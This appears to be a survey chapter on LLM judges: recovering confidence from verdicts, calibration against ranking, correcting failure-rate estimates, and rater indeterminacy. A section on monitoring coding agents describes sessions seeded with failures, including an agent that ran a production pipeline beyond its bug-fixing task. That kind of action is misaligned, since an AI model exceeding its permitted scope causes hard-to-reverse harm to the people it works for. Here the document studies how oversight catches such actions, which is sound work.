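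A judge that always outputs the more likely word outputs "yes" whenever *p*(yes) is above .5. The verdict is therefore the same at .51, where the logits for "yes" and "no" differ by 0.04, as at .99, where they differ by 4.6. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a "yes" leaves the reader with almost one bit of uncertainty at .51 and 0.08 bits at .99.

Gulati and Wunder measured how much information is lost when three small open models check their own answers to mathematics problems and give only a yes-or-no verdict. On school-level problems, Qwen2.5 7B's verdict probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .873, while its printed verdicts reached .582. Across the three models and two sets of problems, the verdict probability scored between .70 and .87, and the printed verdict between .52 and .70. Some of the gap comes from badly placed cut-offs. If Qwen's evidence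 followed two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, verdicts with a neutral cut-off would have reached about .79.

### Four ways to recover the confidence

An operator can read the verdict probability in a single call, without labelled examples, if the model's supplier discloses token probabilities, but fewer suppliers now do. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI returned them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, add that OpenAI's reasoning models do not return them when reasoning is switched on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read token probabilities.

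The operator also has to read the verdict probabilities at the right point in the reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers and reply with one character. Three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of the harder pairs. Software that takes the likelier verdict token at the start of the reply still gets a verdict, but on these pairs it nearly always chose whichever answer came first in the prompt. When the answers swapped places, 90 per cent of these forced verdicts changed, compared with 47 per cent when the judge could finish its reply. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so someone who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

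*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that written reasoning causes a different problem, because the judge states its decision in the text and the verdict token only copies it. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a verdict in a structured format. On public benchmarks, at least 99.4 per cent of the verdict probabilities were above .999. The probabilities were nearly useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones on two benchmarks (AUROC of .52 and .51) and worse than chance on another (.37). They did better on some of the company's own criteria, such as grammar.

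Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can still be informative. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, where the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, 68 to 96 per cent of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but the small differences between them still ranked the answers well.

Repeated sampling does not require token probabilities. The operator runs the judge several times, with some randomness, and counts the verdicts. For a judge that answers directly, the share of "yes" replies is a rough estimate of *p*(yes). If *p*(yes) is .97, ten runs will all return "yes" about three-quarters of the time. For a judge that reasons first, each run can follow a different argument, so the count can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the last token of a single argument. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

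Asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires only ordinary text access. Models have a reputation for giving round numbers and being overconfident, but the wording of the prompt matters. Hsiao tested how well ten leading models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. Warning a model that it had been overconfident and telling it to argue both sides before deciding reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy in all ten. The gap fell from 9.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7 to 9.1 for GPT-5.4. The newer models kept their accuracy under these instructions, while the older ones lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average. Newer models were not always better calibrated, however. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o's gap was 4.1 points, smaller than GPT-5.4's.

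The remaining method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, took a weighted sum of the activations at the last token and fitted the weights to verdicts they already knew to be right or wrong. A probe may need refitting whenever the judge changes.

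| Method | Access | Labelled verdicts | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | Token probabilities | None | 1 |
| Repeated sampling | Replies that vary between runs | None | Several, often 10 |
| Asking for a number | Text only | None | 1 |
| Probe | Internal activations | Often thousands | 1 |

A confidence number can be produced without labelled verdicts, but checking whether it is meaningful requires some, whichever method is used. A good result with one method doesn't carry over to another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. On 490 pairs of answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the average gap between predicted and actual win rates was 0.12 when the judge stated a probability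 and 0.27 when the analyst read it from the token probabilities.

### Calibration and ranking

Glenn Brier proposed a common measure of probability forecasts in 1950. Let *pᵢ* be the stated probability that output *i* is faulty, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and giving every output a probability of .5 scores 0.25.

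A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are faulty and a judge gives each output a 0.3 chance of being faulty. The judge is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.21, but its numbers don't help a reviewer decide what to read. Another judge gives 0.9 to the faulty outputs and 0.8 to the sound ones. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.45, but a reviewer who starts with the highest numbers will find all 30 faulty outputs in the first 30. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0, based on a few checked outputs, would bring the second judge's Brier score down to zero. No such correction can make the first judge's numbers useful for ranking, because they are all the same.

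Confidence estimates for real judges can also be close to accuracy on average but poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench's difficult pairs, Radharapu and colleagues' probe for Llama 70B had an average gap of only 8 points between confidence and accuracy, but its AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was .58, not far above chance. Across their seven judges, AUROC ranged from .52 to .71 for the probes and from .47 to .69 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, where most verdicts were right, the probes were too cautious, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six judges in the main comparison.

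Stronger models are better at ranking their right verdicts above their wrong ones by confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for a verdict and a probability for each possible label. Its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of .89 on RewardBench, .91 on JudgeBench and .83 on HaluEval, a test of whether answers contain invented facts. The JudgeBench figure rests on only about 24 errors.

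Li, Miao and colleagues compared GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper commercial judge that returns label probabilities and writes no text. On HaluEval, GPT-6 had the worse Brier score, 0.213 against 0.196, but the two judges' confidence was about equally useful for ranking their errors. The Brier scores partly reflected faulty labels. After a person checked disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers, GPT-6 scored 0.032 on that sample and JEV scored 0.062.

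### The average of a judge's scores against its most likely score

Token probabilities can also refine a graded rating. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 60 per cent chance of a 7, with the other 40 per cent on an 8 for the first answer and on a 5 for the second. The answers tie if each gets its most likely score, 7, but their averages, weighted by probability, are 7.4 and 6.2. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the most likely score is the binary verdict and the average is the probability of a 1.

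Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible verdicts with its single most likely verdict. They used pairs of answers for which people had already identified the better one, and the judges either scored each answer from 1 to 9 or chose between the two directly. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. When judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time without explaining their scores, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

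Nearly all of both gains came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 per cent of pairs, each of which counted as half right. The average chose the better answer in 72 per cent of these ties, which accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points out of 7.1. Even on a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20 per cent of pairs.

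Written reasoning narrowed the distribution of a model's judgments in every setting that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores for a single RewardBench answer had an average standard deviation of .103 without an explanation and .039 with one. The narrower distribution left less information for the average to capture. In the scoring formats, the average was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The smaller models, however, generally needed to reason when choosing directly between two answers.

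This study used GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, all now old. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding, but with models from the same period. With averaging over a finer scale, Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons on 15 per cent of pairs, down from 23 per cent.

Hsiao's study, which includes newer models, favours stated confidence over averaged token scores. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, stated confidence agreed increasingly with experts' ratings of summaries, while the agreement of averaged token scores fluctuated. In the GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better on the more subjective criteria. Hsiao did not compare the average with the most likely score, so the result of 92 out of 120 may not apply to current judges. Operators also can't calculate the average directly for judges that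 don't expose their token probabilities.

### Reading 50 of 120 flagged outputs

Suppose a judge has rejected 120 outputs, 40 of them faulty, and a reviewer has time to read 50. If the reviewer has only the verdicts, all 120 look the same. By choosing at random, the reviewer would find about 17 of the faulty outputs (40 × 50/120) and leave 23 unread. If the judge also gave its confidence, the reviewer could start with the outputs the judge was most confident were faulty.

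The table shows how many faults this would find for different levels of ranking ability among the 120 outputs, assuming bell curves of equal width:

| Order of reading | Faulty outputs found | Faulty outputs left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17 | 23 |
| AUROC of .7 | 24 | 16 |
| AUROC of .8 | 29 | 11 |
| AUROC of .9 | 34 | 6 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 |

Even a mediocre ranking finds seven more faults than random choice for the same amount of reading. The AUROC here must be calculated from the rejected outputs alone, because a judge may separate glaring faults from excellent work and still order the rejected outputs poorly.

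Qi and colleagues tested a similar use of confidence with GPT-5.4-mini, whose token probabilities were unavailable. They estimated confidence from the judge's written analysis, for example by checking whether its steps supported its verdict and whether its quotations appeared in the source. On three criteria for checking facts and relevance, sending people the least certain 18 to 23 per cent of verdicts caught 71 to 88 per cent of the errors.

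### "Auditing the Judge" on a fixed budget

Gulati and Wunder compared ranking answers for review by the verdict probability with ranking them by a probe on the judge's activations. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH, and each then judged its own answers. The probe used the 32 parts of the network that best separated right answers from wrong ones in the training data.

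With a review budget of 5 per cent, random choice would find 5 per cent of the wrong answers. The two rankings found the following shares:

| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Found by verdict probability | Found by probe | Most any ranking could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6% | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8% | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 18% | 12% | 23% | 28% |
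| Gemma, MATH | 18% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen, MATH | 27% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama, MATH | 49% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is the budget divided by the share of answers that were wrong. When half of the answers are wrong, a reviewer who reads one in twenty can find at most a tenth of the wrong ones. Llama's probe reached that limit on MATH, so nearly every answer it selected was wrong. The probe gained only 2 points there because the limit left little room for improvement.

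Using the verdict probability to choose what to review required no labels and found 1.6 to 6 times as many errors as choosing at random. Using the probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more than the verdict probability did, with a median gain of 7.4. The probe's advantage was less consistent with larger review budgets, and at 20 per cent it had no clear lead for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

These results also show why AUROC can be a poor guide to a particular budget. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, Gulati and Wunder prove that

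average share of errors found, over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

A review budget of 80 per cent therefore counts as much as one of 5 per cent. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the verdict probability (.858 against .873), but at 5 per cent review it found 40 per cent of the errors, while the verdict probability found 31 per cent. The probe is the better choice for someone who can read only one answer in twenty.

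When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on a second, its AUROC was .04 to .27 lower than that of a probe trained on the second set. In five of six cases, it lost its advantage and did worse than the verdict probability. The model's numerical precision and maximum answer length changed along with the problems, so the cause is uncertain. An operator who changed the task or the model's settings would still face the same risk, and would need new labels to check the probe.

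All three models are small, and each judged only its own mathematical work. A probe trained on such judgments may also have learned to detect which answers the model treats as correct rather than which are correct, which would make it less useful where the model is confidently wrong.

### Severity scores from 16 models

Reviewers of AI agents often have too much to read. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research, which builds monitors for AI agents, tested 16 models as judges of 2,904 records of coding sessions. Apollo had another model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, into real sessions. The judges scored each record from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm).

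Apollo chose severity scores over a binary format for three reasons. The scores let a reviewer pick out the worst cases in a large batch. They also let a monitor's user, rather than its builder, set the cut-off. Apollo also expects them to provide a better training signal for monitors. The study didn't test binary verdicts, so it supports these reasons only indirectly.

Spearman's correlation measures ranking by comparing the order of a judge's scores with the order of the reference scores. Mean absolute error measures calibration as the average distance in points between the judge's scores and the reference scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation, at .90. GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower correlation but the lowest error of any single judge, at .90 points.

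Two of Apollo's cases show how judges can rank well while using the scale differently. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline (reference: 8) | Public token (reference: 2) |
|---|---|---|
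| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Five of the seven judges rated the pipeline worse than the token. With a cut-off of 7, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 would have flagged the pipeline and passed the token. Opus 4.8, the best at ranking overall, would have passed both, and a reviewer who saw only its verdicts would not have known that it rated the pipeline worse.

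Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. Repeated runs average out a judge's random variation but not its strictness or leniency, which a judge with the opposite tendency can partly offset. The averaged scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of .91 and an error of .85 points. Apollo picked this pair using the same data on which it measured the result, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

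The reference scores came from a more elaborate process that also used AI models and gave them details of the inserted failures. Apollo's staff agreed with the reference scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. But the test can't reveal errors that the judges and the reference share. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other (.93) more than either did with the reference.

### Whether poorly calibrated confidence is worth collecting

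AI confidence is worth collecting for a reviewer with a fixed amount of time, even if a judge's .9 really means .7 or two judges give the same failure a 2 and a 7. Choosing which 50 of 120 outputs to review depends only on their order, and halving or squaring every probability would leave the same 50 at the top. For this reason, Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure.

This reply doesn't cover every use. If every score of 8 or more triggers an alert, a judge that scores too high can produce more alerts than anyone can read, and one that scores too low can produce almost none. The rule for choosing a cut-off by weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms also needs a real probability.

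Poor calibration can also put a queue out of order when it mixes different kinds of work. Li, Miao and colleagues tried to correct JEV's probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. The best constant was 0.65 for RewardBench, which makes the probabilities more extreme, but 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, which make them less extreme. A JEV probability of .9 therefore meant something different on each task, and a single queue sorted by JEV's confidence would have been partly out of order. The corrections came from small samples, and only the one for HaluEval helped on new data.

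The objection is strongest where even the order of the confidence scores is uninformative. Li, Miao and colleagues had three judges check general responses for invented facts without a reference text. The judges agreed with human labels only 54 to 56 per cent of the time, yet their average confidence was between .91 and .96. JEV's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of .498, no better than chance. The same may be true of the overseer whose confidence was almost identical in its false alarms and its correct acceptances. Sorting by scores like these would save no reading and might lead a reviewer to believe that the unread outputs were safe.

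In other cases, imperfect confidence can still save a lot of work. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the pair to GPT-6. Of 1,610 new pairs, 31 per cent went to GPT-6. This method was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 for every pair and cost 41 per cent as much.

An operator can find out which case applies by checking a sample of verdicts and counting how many errors fall among the least confident ones. A small sample can be enough if the operator chooses the threshold cautiously. With about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45 per cent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li, Miao and colleagues reduced that risk to about 5 per cent by choosing a threshold that still looked acceptable under a pessimistic estimate from the same sample.

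## Estimating failure rates from yes-or-no verdicts

An analyst can estimate how often a system fails without knowing which outputs failed. The judge's mistakes then matter only if they change the total number of failures counted, and the analyst can correct for that if they know how often the judge is wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let π be the true share of faulty outputs. The judge flags faulty outputs at its hit rate *H* and sound ones at its false-alarm rate *F*, so

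flagged rate = π*H* + (1 − π)*F* = *F* + π(*H* − *F*)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged rate − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

If a judge flags 12 per cent of a system's outputs, with *H* = .84 and *F* = .10, the true failure rate is .02/.74, or 2.7 per cent. Of every 1,000 outputs, 27 are faulty, and the judge flags 23 of those along with 97 of the 973 sound ones. About four in five flags are false alarms, but the failure rate can still be calculated correctly from the total number of flags, given *H* and *F*.

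The estimate is sensitive to errors in *F*. If *F* is .08 instead of .10, the same 12 per cent of outputs flagged gives an estimate of .04/.76, or 5.3 per cent, nearly twice the original 2.7 per cent. If *F* is .12, the estimate is zero. The hit rate matters far less, since lowering *H* from .84 to .74 raises the estimate only from 2.7 to 3.1 per cent. Errors in *F* matter so much because faults are rare. Most flags are then false alarms, and a small error in their number is large relative to the number of real faults. If the judge had flagged half of the outputs, changing *F* from .10 to .08 would have raised the estimate only from 54 to 55 per cent.

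### Intervals that include the judge's error rates

Analysts have to estimate *H* and *F* from a sample of outputs that people have also checked. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate therefore has three parts. Let *f* be the flagged rate among *n* outputs, and let the checked sample contain *m*₀ sound outputs and *m*₁ faulty ones:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + π² *H*(1 − *H*)/*m*₁] / (*H* − *F*)²

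The three terms are the uncertainties in the flagged rate, in *F* and in *H*. Dividing by (*H* − *F*)² magnifies all of them when the judge is poor.

Suppose the judge in the example flagged 12 per cent of 10,000 outputs, and people checked 100 sound and 100 faulty outputs to estimate its error rates. The 95 per cent interval for the failure rate would be 1.8 to 3.6 per cent using only the first term, but zero to about 10 per cent using all three. Nearly all of the variance comes from *F*, so running the judge on another 10,000 outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

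Checking more sound outputs would help. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. Here, nearly all of those would go to sound outputs, and the upper end of the interval would fall to about 8 per cent. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the estimated rate there is zero, so the interval can only extend upward. When they estimated how often users preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

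Analysts can also get the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. In a checked sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 others similar. The researchers then drew a new set of papers at random from the originals, drew new values of *H* and *F* plausible given those counts, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

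This method fails if the judge makes no errors of one kind in the checked sample, because every simulated rate for that kind of error is then zero too. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this with a Bayesian calculation, which leaves some probability that the true rate is above zero even when the sample contains no errors.

### When people alone would do better

If people have to check outputs anyway, an operator could skip the judge and estimate the failure rate from the share that people find faulty. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both faulty and sound outputs, the corrected estimate is more precise when the failure rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. If the judge is right 95 per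 cent of the time, the range is 6 to 94 per cent. At 85 per cent or below, the corrected estimate is never more precise. As a rough rule, a good judge improves the estimate only if the system fails more often than the judge is wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

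The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the human labels only to estimate *H* and *F*. It ignores the fact that a random checked sample also shows the failure rate directly. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from that direct estimate and uses the verdicts to adjust it:

estimate = faulty share in checked sample + λ × (flagged rate in all outputs − flagged rate in checked sample)

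Suppose people check 1,000 random outputs and find 27 faulty. The judge flagged 13 per cent of these 1,000 but only 12 per cent of all outputs, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average and the estimate should come down a little. The correction is λ times this one-point difference. With many unchecked outputs, the best λ is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty minus the share of accepted outputs that are faulty, which is .18 for this judge. The estimate is therefore 2.7 − .18 × 1, or about 2.5 per cent. If the verdicts are uninformative, the best λ is zero and the estimate stays at the 2.7 per cent found by human checking.

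Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that no other standard estimator based on the same labels and verdicts is more precise in large samples. Their formulas give the value of 1,000 random human labels when a judge with *H* = .84 and *F* = .10 has also judged a very large number of outputs. The last column assumes that the judge reports its graded evidence in full, and that this evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Each figure is the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

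| Outputs that are faulty | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, with verdicts | Prediction-powered, with graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 160 | 1,160 | 1,530 |
| 50% | 1,220 | 2,220 | 2,730 |

The loss from using yes-or-no verdicts is again largest when faults are rare. Verdicts then provide less than a third of the benefit that the judge's full evidence could, compared with most of it when half of the outputs are faulty.

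Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, using 10 per cent of the human votes as the checked sample. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, too wide to be of much use. The tuned prediction-powered intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, but an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 checked votes alone would be about 0.25 wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed too little with users for their verdicts to improve the estimates noticeably. In these tests *H* − *F* was between .14 and .46, compared with .74 in the example above.

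### New systems and old labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction still has the advantage that the checked sample doesn't need to have the same failure rate as the outputs being measured. *H* and *F* describe how the judge treats faulty and sound outputs, however many there are of each. An operator can therefore label a collection of outputs once and reuse the error rates when the failure rate changes. Lee and colleagues simulated test data in which 50 per cent of answers were correct, and varied that rate from 25 to 75 per cent in the checked sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered estimate became biased.

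Reusing the labels for a different system is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. If a newer system's remaining faults are subtler, *H* will be lower. *F* can change too, as it did when overseers saw a more detailed account of how an assistant had chosen a restaurant.

If the error rates do stay the same, comparing two systems is much easier than measuring either one, because *F* cancels:

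π₁ − π₂ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (*H* − *F*)

Suppose the judge flags 12 per cent of the old version's outputs and 16 per cent of the new one's. The new version's failure rate is then 5.4 percentage points higher if *F* is .10 and 5.3 points higher if *F* is .08, so the uncertainty about *F* that made the earlier estimate unreliable hardly affects this one. But if the new version's style raises *F* from .10 to .14 for its outputs alone, the flagged rate will rise from 12 to 16 per cent even if the failure rate stays the same.

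An analyst who suspects this has to correct each system separately, which brings back the uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, correcting two experimental conditions separately gave an interval of −15 to +20 percentage points for the difference between their rates, which is too wide to show which condition had the higher rate.

### When "yes" and "no" are both reasonable

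These corrections treat the human label as the truth. That is fair if the question is whether a program passes its tests, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic or an answer is helpful. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when a criterion can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

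Raters can be asked for a verdict in two ways. *Forced choice* requires a rater to pick one answer. A *response set* lets the rater mark every reasonable answer, so a yes-or-no question has three possible results: only "yes", only "no", or both. A rater who would have marked both must choose one under forced choice, and people and AI models may choose differently.

Suppose a person and a judge read 100 comments and both consider the same 35 clearly toxic, the same 35 clearly harmless, and the other 30 defensible either way. Forced to choose, the person labels those 30 harmless and the judge labels them toxic. Their verdicts then match on only 70 comments, with a kappa of .45, even though they agree completely about all 100.

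The failure rate is also affected, since the person calls 35 per cent of the comments toxic and the judge calls 65 per cent toxic. The Rogan–Gladen correction would treat the judge's extra flags as false alarms and lower its rate to 35 per cent. The corrected rate reproduces the person's habit of calling doubtful comments non-toxic, which is no more correct than the judge's habit of calling them toxic.

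Forced choice can also hide disagreement. If the person thinks only "no" is reasonable, and the judge thinks both answers are reasonable but picks "no", their verdicts match. Analysts can't recover the response sets from the verdicts, because many different sets produce the same verdicts. For instance, if 40 per cent of raters call a comment toxic, the other 60 per cent may all find that label unreasonable, or many of them may find it reasonable too.

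### Choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement

In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues tested the usual practice of choosing a judge by its agreement with human verdicts. They used five commercial models to judge comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They then measured how often each model would make the same decision as people about whether to suppress a comment. The rule was to suppress it if at least a certain share of raters, such as half, would accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer.

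The human ratings were forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They called this probability β and tried a range of values. If a share *y* of people chose "toxic", the share who would accept it is

*y* + β(1 − *y*)

When β is zero, a comment reaches the halfway mark only if at least half of the raters chose "toxic". When β is .3, 29 per cent is enough, so many more comments count as toxic. Even a β of .05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments, presumably because many comments were just below the halfway mark.

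Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human verdicts most often, and when β was zero it also made the best decisions about suppressing comments. When β was .3 or more, Mistral Small made the best decisions. At .3, choosing Sonnet for its agreement with human verdicts would have led to decisions that matched people's 34.5 per cent less often than Mistral Small's did.

The published paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports a loss of up to 31 per cent from choosing a judge in the usual way. That figure should replace the earlier one as a guide to how large the loss can be. In an intermediate draft, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of the fluency of news summaries. Choosing the judge by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

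All of this depends on β, which Guerdan and colleagues never measured in people. They argue that .3 is plausible because the two judges that agreed best with people had values of .32 and .44 when asked both ways. But the other three judges had values between .04 and .11, and a model's willingness to mark both answers is weak evidence that people would do the same. The experiments show that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement can lead to the wrong choice, but they don't show how often this happens. The models tested are also old by now.

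Measuring β would take little work. In simulations based on the same tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that rating 100 items both ways was enough to choose judges almost as well as with response sets for every item.

### A "maybe" option

The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues propose is to add a third answer, "maybe", for raters to use whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In the example with 100 comments, the person and the judge would then agree on every one. An analyst could report that 35 per cent are clearly toxic and another 30 per cent are toxic on some readings, and let whoever sets the policy decide how to treat the second group.

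Evaluators may use "maybe" to avoid deciding, and how much information this loses depends on which outputs get that answer. If the evaluator reserves "maybe" for outputs whose evidence falls in the middle, and the evidence is normally distributed, three answers keep more information than a yes-or-no split at the median until "maybe" covers nearly four-fifths of the outputs. If the evaluator instead says "maybe" at random to save effort, each one is a lost verdict, so using it for 20 per cent of outputs loses 20 per cent of the information.

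An operator can check which of these is happening by including some clear cases. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports a similar check on ties, where a judge gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, tied on 12 of 14 pairs when the answers came from near-identical systems, but on only 2 of 20 when one system was deliberately unhelpful. This suggests that the judge mostly tied when the answers differed little in quality. But in a larger sample, the same judge gave 61 per cent of answers a score of exactly 0.85, so some of its ties probably occurred because it gave that score so often.

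Raters should also answer "maybe" only when the criterion allows both answers. A judge that can't tell whether a program works is uncertain about a fact, and a clearer criterion won't help. If raters use "maybe" for both cases, the operator won't know whether to rewrite the criterion or find a better judge. A gate still has to let each output through or stop it, so there the operator can ask for a forced yes-or-no verdict as well as the "maybe", and send the doubtful outputs to a person when one is available.

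## Comparing two answers gives order without distance

An evaluator can avoid having to choose a cut-off by comparing two outputs and naming the better one. The result still has only two possible values, A or B, but it loses different information than a yes-or-no verdict does.

### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry formula

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described how such comparisons work in 1927. The evaluator picks the output whose evidence (quality *q* plus some error) is higher. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, so

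P(A beats B) = Φ((*q*_A − *q*_B) / √2)

Suppose output A is sound, output B is faulty and the evaluator's discrimination is d′. The average evidence for A is then d′ higher than for B, and the evaluator picks A with probability Φ(d′/√2). For d′ = 2 this is Φ(1.41), or 92 per cent, the same as the evaluator's AUROC.

The evaluator's strictness does not affect this figure. If a harsh evaluator marks everything down by *h*, the gap becomes (*q*_A − *h*) − (*q*_B − *h*), and *h* cancels. Strictness does affect yes-or-no verdicts, whose AUROC fell from 0.84 with a neutral cut-off to 0.74 when the cut-off moved by one standard deviation. Subtracting one graded score from another also cancels *h*, so comparing answers has this advantage over verdicts but not over graded scores.

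Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, which is easier to calculate with and which most people now use. It gives each output a score *s*, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

With a gap of 1, the better output wins 73 per cent of comparisons; with a gap of 2, it wins 88 per cent, and with a gap of 3, 95 per cent. To fit the model, a program adjusts the scores until each output's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For example, if A beats B in three comparisons out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or 1.1. If B also beats C in three out of four, the model places A 2.2 above C and predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, although nobody has compared them.

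### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose one pair of answers scores 9 and 8 out of 10, and another pair scores 3 and 2. An accurate evaluator reports that the first answer is better in each pair, even though the first pair is good and the second is bad. Both formulas use only the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding 6 to every score doesn't change the results. Even a million comparisons among a system's outputs couldn't show whether they were all excellent or all dangerous, so comparisons alone can't determine which outputs a gate should let through.

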